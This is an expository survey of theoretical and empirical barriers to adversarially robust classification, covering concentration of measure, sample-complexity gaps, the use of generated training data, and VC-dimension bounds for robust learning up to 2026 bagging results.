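# Computational and sample-complexity barriers to adversarially robust learning

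## What robust learning asks for, and five ways it can stand

Adversarially robust learning is the study of how to train a classifier that stays correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The subject grew out of a weakness in neural networks for images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a picture of an elephant that a network labels correctly, but confidently labels a clock after a faint change to the pixels. A person looking at the altered picture would still see an elephant with a little noise. To produce such a picture, an attacker adjusts the pixels step by step in whatever direction lowers the probability the trained network gives to the right answer, while keeping every pixel within a small fixed distance of its original value.

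This weakness persists even on easy datasets. The best classifiers correctly label nearly all the unaltered test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained what was then the most robust network for CIFAR-10. It correctly labelled 74% of the pictures when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

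### Ordinary error and robust error

A classifier h takes an input x and returns a label. Examples (x, y), each an input with its correct label, come at random from some distribution. The ordinary error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

ordinary error = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ]

The perturbation set U(x) contains the altered versions of x that the adversary may substitute for it. Usually it holds everything within some distance r of x, including x itself, and r is then the perturbation radius. The robust error is the probability that a fresh example has at least one allowed alteration that the classifier gets wrong:

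robust error = Pr[ h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x) ]

In this formula, y is the label of the original input, and the altered input keeps that label. Some papers instead compare h(x′) with the correct label of x′. The two definitions agree as long as no allowed alteration changes the correct label.

A classifier can have a small ordinary error and still have a robust error of 100%. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over two stretches of a line, from 0 to 1, where the label is "left", and from 2 to 3, where it is "right". Each stretch is divided into intervals of length 0.01, and a classifier is wrong on the first 0.0001 of each interval and correct on the rest. Its ordinary error is 1%. But every input is within 0.01 of a point that the classifier gets wrong, so with r = 0.01 the adversary can always cause an error, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels everything below 1.5 "left"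 and everything above it "right" has zero error of both kinds.

### Examples, computing time and secrets

A learner receives m random training examples from an unknown distribution and must output a classifier that does well on fresh ones. Its sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error e with a given confidence, say 99%. The definition includes a confidence level because an unlucky draw can mislead any learner.

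For ordinary error, that number depends mainly on how flexible the class of candidate classifiers is. The VC dimension v measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that answer "yes" inside some interval of the line and "no" outside it can label two points in all four ways. They can't label three points in every way, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one, so v = 2. For half-planes, v = 3. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary learning takes about v/e examples if we assume some classifier in the class is perfect, and about v/e² without that assumption.

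Robust learning has the same two settings. In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class has zero robust error. The agnostic setting doesn't assume this, and the learner only aims for robust error within e of the lowest in the class.

Computing time is a separate resource. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A learner may have enough examples to determine a good classifier but no efficient way to find it.

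Most evidence that this can happen comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the factors. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of cryptography assumes they do. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but no efficient observer without the key can tell it from a random function. Such an observer also cannot predict the function's value at a new input, however many values it has seen, so pseudorandom functions are useful for building tasks that defeat every efficient learner.

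### Five possibilities

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives four mutually exclusive explanations for why trained classifiers stay vulnerable. Later work by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn added a fifth, that robust classifiers exist but all of them are too slow to run. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) orders the five so that each accepts what the previous one denies.

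| Possibility | A robust classifier exists | It can run efficiently | A modest number of examples suffices | Training can be efficient | A task of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | no | – | – | – | Images from a smooth generator with many Gaussian inputs |
| One exists, but none is efficient to run | yes | no | – | – | Tasks built from functions that are hard to compute on average |
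| An efficient one exists, but learning it takes many examples | yes | yes | no | – | Telling apart two Gaussian clusters |
| Examples suffice, but training is infeasible | yes | yes | yes | no | Tasks built from pseudorandom functions |
| Everything is feasible, though perhaps nobody has found the algorithm | yes | yes | yes | yes | The two stretches of line above |

These are properties of a task, so different tasks can belong in different rows, and an example in one row proves nothing about photographs or spam. The grid is also coarse, because Degwekar and colleagues define efficiency as polynomial time and success as a large constant accuracy. They warn that a finer account would include the trade-off between the two. Their standards for existence and hardness are strict, however. They say a robust classifier exists if one can label every allowed alteration correctly for more than 99%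 of inputs. They call a task hard if a single efficient adversary can alter inputs so that no efficient classifier (or, for the training question, no efficiently learned one) does noticeably better than a coin toss.

### Whether a robust classifier can fail to exist

The top row comes first because the other rows are irrelevant if it describes the tasks people care about. It can hold when inputs from two different classes both lie within r of the same point, because any label for that point is then wrong for at least one of them. In high dimensions this can affect almost every input, even when the classes meet only along a boundary.

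Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a short proof for data on the surface of a unit sphere in d dimensions. Take any classifier and choose a label that it gives to at most half of the sphere. The region with other labels then covers at least half. Now fatten that region by r in every direction. By a classical isoperimetric inequality, the result is at least as large as a hemisphere fattened by r, which covers at least

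1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)r²/2)

of the sphere. An input of the chosen class is safe only if it lies outside the fattened region, so the safe inputs occupy at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)r²/2) of the sphere. To turn area into probability, multiply by V, the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the whole sphere.

The exponential term makes the fraction of safe inputs very small when d is large. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so d = 3,072. If r = 0.1 and two classes each fill one hemisphere evenly (V = 2), fewer than one in three million inputs from the chosen class are safe, whatever the classifier.

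The sphere is one case of concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional spaces for nearly all points to lie close to any set of substantial probability. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the general version, counting an altered input as an error if the classifier's label differs from that input's own correct label. If the region where the classifier errs has probability 1%, concentration implies that at least half of the space is close to it, and applying concentration again shows that almost all of the space is. Any error region of probability 1% has this effect, whereas the slivers on the line had to be carefully spaced. When the coordinates of an input are independent of one another, the adversary needs to change only on the order of √d of them.

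*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes a more realistic assumption than that images fill a sphere evenly. A generator turns k independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and a change of size t in those numbers moves the image by at most Lt. If no label covers more than half of the images, for over 80% of them an image change of size 2L is enough to alter the classifier's answer. After rescaling, a typical image has size about √k, so this change is small relative to the image whenever L is far below √k.

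All three arguments depend on the data being spread out, which is their weak point. In the sphere bound, this assumption enters through V. If a class fills only a ten-millionth of the sphere, V is at least ten million, and the bound no longer excludes anything in the numerical case above. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also prove a version for a cube, which suits pixel values better, but for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel its simple form gives a negative number, and so no information, even for a perfectly even class. High dimension alone doesn't make classifiers vulnerable. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels can raise the dimension without limit, but the change needed to fool every classifier grows in exact proportion to the size of the image. Shafahi and colleagues conclude by calling the question of inevitability "ill-posed", since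 the answer varies with the data, the adversary and the measure of distance.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) formalize the escape in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must put nearly all of its probability on a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with d. They call such data "concentrated", which is close to the opposite of what concentration of measure requires. Small volume alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set. A robust classifier does exist if each class has its own small set and the sets are more than about 2r apart.

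Their example is again on the sphere. One class lies in a small cap around a point P, with distance from P uniform between 0 and 0.1, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density rises without limit towards P, so V is infinite and the sphere bound is vacuous. Yet a perturbation of size r = 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of that class out of the cap. In high dimensions nearly all of the other class lies far from the cap, so a single hyperplane separates the two classes robustly.

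Whether the theorems apply depends on the data. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, pointed out that nobody knew whether they applied to images. They proposed measuring concentration by searching, among sets of a given probability, for the one that grows least when expanded to include all points within the allowed perturbation. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, they found that concentration still leaves room for robustness above 93%, up from an earlier estimate of about 82%. Because they found a slow-growing set and not a classifier, the result doesn't show that 93% is attainable, but it does show that concentration cannot explain the lower robustness of current networks. *Understanding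 Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a proper limit must take the labels into account as well as the inputs.

The distances between classes support the same conclusion. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures in CIFAR-10, measured by the pixel that differs most. It was 0.212 between two training pictures and 0.220 between a test picture and a training picture, while the usual attack radius is 0.031. If whole classes, and not just the samples, lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust, because an alteration of size r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from any other. The full classes may come closer than 2r somewhere, but such cases must be rare, or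 some would have turned up in the samples. This classifier also requires knowing where the classes lie, which is what a learner has to find out.

Bubeck and colleagues offer human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, with a low but nonzero error rate. Fawzi and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many inputs. Human vision may not be completely robust, however. Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered versions of one picture, without a time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Participants chose the version that the attacker had pushed towards "cat" a few percentage points more often than chance. This is a slight bias in a forced choice, a much weaker effect than mistaking one object for another.

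Bartoldson and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. In a small study, they estimate that people give the original label to about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and they attribute the rest to attacks that changed the picture so much that the label no longer fit. But those attacks were designed to fool a network. Robust error is measured on the worst alteration for the classifier being tested, and nobody can search for the worst alteration for a person as they can for a network, so 90% probably overstates people's robust accuracy.

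The top row of the table therefore holds for some mathematical distributions but is unlikely to explain ordinary pictures. It has not been ruled out for pictures, since no one has constructed a classifier that reaches the human figure. But the same study estimates that current training methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach that figure, even with unlimited data. This suggests that the obstacle may be the computation needed to find a robust classifier, rather than whether one exists.

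A related question is whether the barriers to robust learning show that no efficiently trained imitator can match a Bayes mixture. An imitator is a learner that predicts or reproduces a demonstrator's behaviour. The Bayes mixture, the ideal against which imitators can be measured, is an uncomputable predictor that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses and has a guarantee on every sequence.

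## A task where accuracy needs one example and robustness needs many

A robust classifier can exist and run quickly even when a learner has too few examples to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task where this happens. One training example is enough to bring the ordinary error below 1%, but the number needed for a low robust error grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. More computing power doesn't help, because the examples contain too little information.

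### Two Gaussian clouds

The two classes have labels +1 and −1. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the centres of the clouds are opposite points, θ and −θ. A fair coin toss decides the label y, and the input is

x = yθ + σg

where g consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and σ is the noise level. The centre θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. The noise level is a constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate is therefore much larger than the signal, and a classifier has to pool weak evidence from all the coordinates.

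The learner doesn't know θ but can estimate it from the training data. Multiplying each training input by its label centres both clouds on θ, and averaging the m results gives a weight vector w, which is θ plus noise of size σ/√m in every coordinate. To classify a new input, the learner computes the score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and predicts its sign.

Suppose the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r. The best attack on such a linear rule moves each coordinate by the full r in the direction that lowers the correct label's score. This reduces that score by r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so an input is safe only if its original score was higher than that.

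The noise left in w mostly cancels in the score, where positive and negative terms offset each other. But the adversary's gain is a sum of absolute values, so every noisy weight adds to it. A rough estimate of w can therefore classify ordinary inputs very accurately and still be useless against the adversary.

Suppose d = 10,000, each coordinate of the centre is +1 or −1, the noise is σ = 10/3, and r = 1/2. The average score for the correct label is then about 10,000, however many examples the learner has.

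| Training examples | Average score for the correct label | What the adversary can remove | Typical robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 13,900 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,200 | about 60% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 7,800 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | practically zero |

With one training example, scores vary from input to input by about 1,160. The average score is more than eight times that, so the ordinary error is practically zero. But the adversary can lower a score by 13,900, which is enough to defeat nearly every input. After 100 examples, the weights contain almost no noise, and the adversary can lower a score by only 5,000, the same amount as if the learner knew θ exactly.

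Four examples are enough for robustness here, so the gap between ordinary and robust learning is small at this size, but it widens as the dimension grows. While noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ/√m, and the adversary's gain falls below the score once m exceeds roughly 0.64r²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed grows as r²√d. With d = 100,000,000, σ = 100/3 and the same r, one example still gives almost perfect ordinary accuracy, but a robust error of 1% takes about 220 examples.

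Schmidt and colleagues prove this growth for r up to 1/4 and a small enough noise constant. Under these conditions, averaging a constant times r²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. If each coordinate changes by at most d^(−1/4)/4, a single example is enough for robustness too.

### Why a cleverer learner needs almost as many

Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm, including those that don't output a linear rule. Given fewer than a constant times r²√d/log d examples, any learner has an expected robust error close to 1/2. The number of examples that suffices for averaging exceeds this only by a logarithmic factor and constants, so a better method couldn't reduce it by much.

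The proof treats θ as random, with standard Gaussian coordinates. Once the learner has seen m examples, everything it can know about θ is contained in a Gaussian distribution around a point c, the average of the examples shrunk towards zero:

c = m/(m + σ²) × average

As far as the learner can tell, a fresh positive input comes from a Gaussian centred at c, and a fresh negative input from an equally wide Gaussian centred at −c. The adversary subtracts c from every positive input and adds c to every negative one. Both Gaussians are then centred at zero, so the altered input carries no information about its label, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

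The adversary can do this only if no coordinate of c is larger than r. Each coordinate of c is Gaussian with standard deviation √(m/(m + σ²)), which is small when m is far below σ². The largest of d such numbers is about √(2 log d) times the standard deviation, which is the source of the logarithm in the bound. If m is at most r²σ²/(8 log d), every coordinate is within r with probability at least 1 − 1/d, so the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. Substituting σ² ∝ √d gives the bound.

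No proof could push the error above 1/2 for every learner, because a classifier that always answers "+1" is right on half of the inputs whatever the adversary does. The proof also uses a weak attack. It applies one fixed shift to each class, and the adversary can compute these shifts from the training data without looking at the classifier, so the same shifts work against every learner trained on those data. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the known fact that a picture altered to fool one neural network often fools others.

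The bound is better evidence of how the required number of examples grows with d than of the number itself. When d = 100,000,000, the argument rules out success with up to about seven examples, while averaging uses about 220. When d = 10,000, the argument doesn't rule out success with even one example.

It also assumes that the learner starts with no useful knowledge of θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out two reasons the result might not apply to real images. The images may have much less noise than the model assumes, or an algorithm may work for the values of θ that occur in practice and fail for most others. Such an algorithm would need prior knowledge built into it.

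### Binary features and the thresholding step

A second task in the same paper shows how much such knowledge can help. Each coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1. The sign pattern is θ for one class and −θ for the other, and each coordinate agrees with its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where the bias τ is of order d^(−1/4). As with the Gaussian clouds, multiplying one training example by its label gives a linear rule with an ordinary error of at most 1%.

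For linear rules, robustness also requires a similar number of examples. If d = 10,000 and τ = 0.15, each coordinate agrees with the pattern 65% of the time. The rule from one example gives the correct label an average score of 900, with a spread of about 100. All its weights are +1 or −1, so the adversary can lower the score by 10,000r. An r of 0.09 is enough to cancel the average score. A learner that knew θ exactly would have an average score of 3,000 and withstand changes of nearly 0.3 to each coordinate.

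Schmidt and colleagues prove that a linear learner needs at least about r²d/log d examples to get from the first rule to the second, or about √d/log d when r is comparable to τ. When r exceeds 3τ (0.45 here), every linear rule has a robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data.

One example is again enough if the classifier replaces each coordinate of the input with its sign before applying the one-example rule. A change of less than 1 cannot flip the sign of +1 or −1, so this nonlinear thresholding step recovers the original input exactly. The robust error therefore equals the ordinary error for every r below 1.

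Thresholding works because the true coordinates lie far from the threshold at zero. In the Gaussian task, many coordinates lie so close to zero that a small change flips their sign, and the lower bound there applies to every learning method, including thresholding. Two tasks can therefore be equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense but differ by a factor of about √d in the number of examples needed for robustness. This number depends on the data distribution, and a learner benefits from a favorable distribution only if its method suits it.

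### The image experiments of 2018

Schmidt and colleagues tested both ideas on three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), and CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training, the standard way to make a network robust. At each training step, an attack alters the images to raise the network's loss, and the network then learns from the altered images with their original labels.

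The CIFAR-10 result gave the clearest reason to suspect a shortage of data. Under attack, the network labeled almost all of its training pictures correctly but only 47% of the test pictures, a gap of about 50 percentage points. That 47% was still the best published figure at the time. Ordinary test accuracy was about 87% (the paper misprints this as an error rate), so the overfitting mainly affected robust accuracy. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with little difference between training and test pictures.

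To measure the effect of data, they trained networks on random subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one. At each size they kept the best result over several training settings. In all three collections, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more pictures than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN was the most informative because it has over 600,000 training pictures, enough for both kinds of accuracy to level off. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy.

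MNIST pictures are almost purely black and white, so they resemble the binary task. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer of two channels. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and for a threshold t, one channel passes only the brightness above t and the other only the brightness above 1 − t. If an attacker brightens a black pixel by less than t, both channels still output zero.

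Networks with this layer needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. Adding the layer, with no other change to the network or its training, gave nearly the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The original network could have learned such a layer, so the benefit came from not having to learn it. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

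These experiments are in one respect weaker evidence than the theorem, whose lower bound covers all algorithms on an artificial task. The experiments test only one training method on real images, so they don't show whether the images contain too little information or the method uses it badly.

### Extra pictures without labels

Robustness in the Gaussian task still needs about r²√d inputs, but hardly any of them need labels. One labelled example already gives a rule that is almost never wrong on unaltered inputs. The learner can use that rule to label further inputs, then average them all as if the labels had been supplied. In the worked example, one labelled input and three unlabelled ones work as well as four labelled ones.

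Carmon and colleagues (2019) and Alayrac and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to images. They used an ordinary network to label many extra images, then ran adversarial training on those and the originals. RobustBench, a public collection and ranking of robust networks, lists the network of Carmon and colleagues at 59.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. This figure comes from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that has become the usual test. The 47% figure from 2018 came from a single attack on a different network, so the difference between the two is only a rough measure of how much the extra images helped.

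### Generated pictures

Later work replaced collected pictures with artificial ones from a generative model, which can supply any number of them. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares several such results for one large network design. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 64.20% in 2021 with one million generated pictures, and Gowal and colleagues reached 66.11% the same year with 100 million. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with only 50 million pictures from a better generator, so the quality of the pictures mattered as well as their number.

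In a more controlled test, Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 85 million parameters several times for the same number of steps, varying only the share of generated images. They measured robust accuracy with a single strong attack rather than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
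| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised both robust and ordinary accuracy by about 17 points, so the gap between the two stayed at about 20 points. But ordinary accuracy improved with less generated data, which fits the theory. A 10% share of generated images produced more than two thirds of the total gain in ordinary accuracy and only a third of the gain in robust accuracy. Vision transformers overfit small datasets more readily than older designs, so the effect may be smaller for other networks.

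These gains complicate the claim that CIFAR-10 is too small. The generators usually learn from the same 50,000 pictures that make up its training set. In that case, the generated pictures cannot contain any information about cats or ships beyond what those 50,000 pictures and the generator's design supply. If the generated pictures still raise robust accuracy by many points, the original set held information that adversarial training alone had failed to extract. At least part of the shortage that Schmidt and colleagues observed was therefore a weakness of the training method.

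### What more data closed, and what it left

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this remedy can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the pictures. The best use of a fixed amount of compute was to increase N and D at about the same rate. By this standard, earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they had seen. A network with 79 million parameters, trained according to the formula, beat a 267-million-parameter predecessor by about one point with the same training compute.

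Their most robust network reached 73.71% using 300 million different generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack runs inside every training step. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a slightly higher 74.97% for a vision transformer with 302 million parameters. They used 50 million generated pictures and trained for the equivalent of 10,000 passes through CIFAR-10, or about 500 million pictures counting repeats. At the speed they report, this would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The two networks differ in design and generated data, but their results are only about one point apart.

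Extra data mainly closed the gap between accuracy under attack on training pictures and on test pictures. In 2018 that gap was about 50 points, because a network could memorize how to resist attacks on 50,000 particular pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula to runs in which the network saw almost every picture only once, so memorizing did not help. The errors that remain in such runs must have other causes, such as limited network size and training, imperfect generated pictures, or attacks that spoil the picture itself.

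Perfect pictures would help only modestly. For a budget of 10²⁵ operations, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61 with pictures from one of the best generators and 0.53 with perfect ones. Even with a network and dataset of unlimited size, the loss with perfect pictures would still be 0.48.

Under AutoAttack, the 73.71% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of these as spoiled after three of the researchers and GPT-4 had tried to label them. Leaving out the spoiled pictures raises the network's score to 79.49%. The other 1,902 misclassified pictures, 19% of the test set, were still recognizable. This split is approximate because only three people, all from one team, did the human labeling.

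The difference between ordinary and robust accuracy has shrunk more slowly. On CIFAR-10, it fell from about 40 points in the 2018 experiment to about 21 points for Wu and colleagues' network, which labels 95.76% of unaltered pictures correctly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, their best network has 82.45% ordinary accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy, a difference of 38 points.

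*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones, including networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy of the ImageNet networks ranges from 26% to 64% when each pixel can change by up to 4/255, half the usual radius for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, every robust network in the comparison also had lower ordinary accuracy than an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Where the designs matched directly, the loss was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

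## What robustness costs in examples when the distribution is unknown

The Gaussian task assumes that the data form two round clouds, so the learner only has to find their centres. Learning theorists usually assume much less. They fix a class of classifiers and ask how many examples are enough whatever the distribution. For seven years, the best general bound for robust learning could be exponentially larger than the one for ordinary learning. Two preprints from August and September 2026 reduce it to the ordinary bound, up to a constant factor.

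### A finite list of candidates

The simplest case is a finite list of K classifiers, at least one of which has zero robust error. The natural method is robust empirical risk minimization, which chooses the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates this method for neural networks.

Suppose a classifier on the list has a robust error above e. The probability that it makes no robust error on m random examples is less than (1 − e)^m. Adding this up over the list, the probability that any bad classifier looks perfect is less than K(1 − e)^m, which is below 1% once

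m ≥ (ln K + ln 100)/e

With a million classifiers and e = 1%, about 1,840 examples are enough. Doubling the number of classifiers adds only about 70 more. The size of the perturbation sets doesn't affect this number, because a classifier either passes an example or fails it, however many alterations the example allows.

Bubeck and colleagues prove a version that doesn't need a perfect classifier. If the best robust error on the list is e₀, the learner can get within e of it using a constant times (e₀ + e)/e² × log K examples. They extend this to infinite families of distributions that a finite list can approximate, such as the outputs of neural generators of limited size. They take the result as evidence that a shortage of examples is not the main reason classifiers are vulnerable.

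### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

Most useful classes, such as half-planes, are infinite. Ordinary learning theory handles them by counting the label patterns they can produce on a sample. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label m points in at most about m^v ways, so it behaves like a finite class whose size has a logarithm of about v log m.

For robust minimization, the relevant count is the number of patterns of robust errors. A classifier makes a robust error on an example if it misclassifies any point in the example's perturbation set, which can be infinite. There can therefore be far more of these patterns than the VC dimension suggests.

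*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs an extreme case with 300 inputs whose correct label is "+" and whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that an adversary can fool on exactly those 100. It answers "−" at a single point in each of their perturbation sets and "+" everywhere else. No two classifiers share a "−" point.

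The VC dimension of this class is only 1, because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. Two points that the same classifier labels "−" always get the same label, two points that different classifiers label "−" are never both "−", and every other point is always "+".

Now suppose the data come evenly from 200 of the 300 inputs. The classifier that is weak at the other 100 has zero robust error, so the task is realizable. A proper learner, which must output a member of the class, receives 100 training examples and so sees at most 100 of the 200 inputs. Its output has 100 weak inputs. It does best by choosing a classifier whose weak inputs are all unseen, but at least half of the unseen inputs are among the 200. On average, at least 50 of the weak inputs are therefore among the 200 as well, so the average robust error is at least 50/200, or 25%.

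The same construction works for any number of examples m, with 3m inputs in place of 300. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions of all sizes into one class that still has VC dimension 1. However many examples a proper learner sees, there is a distribution on which its robust error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect classifier.

An improper learner can output a classifier outside the class, which makes the 300-input example easy. The learner can output the majority vote of any three different classifiers from that example's class. At most one of them answers "−" at any point, so the vote is "+" everywhere and its robust error is zero.

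The construction needs perturbation sets with an enormous number of points. If each set has at most k members, m training examples have at most mk altered versions, which the class can label in about (mk)^v ways. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved that robust minimization then succeeds with about (v log k)/e examples, ignoring smaller logarithms.

Digital pictures are finite in this sense. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each with the usual 256 brightness levels. If each value can change by up to 8 levels either way, it has 17 options, so k is about 17^3072 and its natural logarithm is about 8,700. Robust minimization eventually succeeds on such pictures with enough examples, but its guarantee could be thousands of times weaker than the ordinary one. Montasser and colleagues point out that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of log k, but they leave open whether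 this is true for the classes that correspond to real neural networks.

### Boosting and the bound of 2019

For the general case, Montasser and colleagues designed an improper learner that always succeeds when the VC dimension v is finite. It first applies robust minimization to every small group of the m training examples, with a group size proportional to v, which produces about m^v classifiers.

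The learner then combines classifiers from the list by boosting, which builds a vote in rounds. In each round, the learner puts more weight on the altered inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, then adds a classifier that is right on more than two thirds of the total weight. After enough rounds, the vote is right on every allowed alteration of every training example.

The vote's success on the training examples carries over to fresh ones because a small number of the training examples determine the vote. If s of the m examples determine it, the learner has at most m^s possible outputs, and the finite-list argument applies with a logarithm of s log m. Here s is the number of voters times the size of a group.

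The number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension v*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of classifiers and inputs swapped. It is the largest number of classifiers that can give every possible pattern of answers as the input varies. For the classifiers that answer "yes" inside an interval, v* = 2. Two overlapping intervals give all four patterns, since a point can lie in both, in either one alone, or in neither. Three intervals would need to give eight patterns, but their six endpoints divide the line into at most seven stretches.

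If about v* voters are drawn at random from a large vote, their split is close to that of the full vote on every input at once. The learner can therefore keep only those voters, so about v·v* training examples determine its output. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gives bounds of v·v*/e examples in the realizable setting and v·v*/e² in the agnostic setting.

For linear classifiers, v* is about as large as v, so the bound is roughly v²/e. But in general v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10 this is 2,047, which makes the robust bound about two thousand times the ordinary one. Montasser and colleagues knew of no class that needs so many examples, and asked whether a better learner or analysis could reduce the exponential dependence on v to a linear one.

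Their learner was also far too slow to use, because it runs robust minimization about m^v times and its boosting step takes about m^(v·v*) more time and memory.

### The 2026 bounds

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, answered the question with a much simpler learner based on bagging, an old method that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes their majority vote. For each classifier, the learner picks a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and applies robust minimization to them. About v* classifiers are enough. In the realizable setting, the robust error of the vote is of order v/m with high probability, so the learner needs about v/e examples.

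Voting helps because the adversary must find a single alteration that at least half of the voters get wrong. To defeat one classifier, the adversary only has to find that classifier's own weak point, and in the counterexample there always is one.

For any fixed rule that assigns one allowed alteration to each input, learning to label the altered inputs is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most v. Robust minimization makes no errors on its training examples under the rule, so a typical voter is wrong on only about v/m of fresh inputs altered by the rule, up to a logarithmic factor that a sharper argument removes. This holds for the rule that picks, for each input, the alteration that the most voters mislabel. If voters are wrong on a fraction v/m of these altered inputs on average, at least half of the voters can be wrong together on at most about 2v/m of the inputs.

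Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same bound independently a few weeks later. Their learner forms each voter's training set by keeping every example with probability 1/2, a scheme they call binomial bagging. They also settle the agnostic setting. If e* is the lowest robust error in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ their learner achieves

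robust error ≤ e* + C( √(e*·(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m )

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the task. When e* = 0, the excess error is of order v/m. When e* is a fixed positive number, the square root dominates, and coming within e of the best classifier takes about v/e² examples. The bound also covers the cases in between, where the best classifier is good but not perfect.

| Result | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | Runs of robust minimization, realizable |
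|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | v/e | v/e² | – |
| Montasser and colleagues | v·v*/e | v·v*/e² | m^v |
| Montasser | v/e | v/e² | v* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | v/e | v/e² | 2^m, or about m·v* with randomly chosen subsets |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Montasser's agnostic bound has extra logarithmic factors, which Hanneke and Shaeiri remove.

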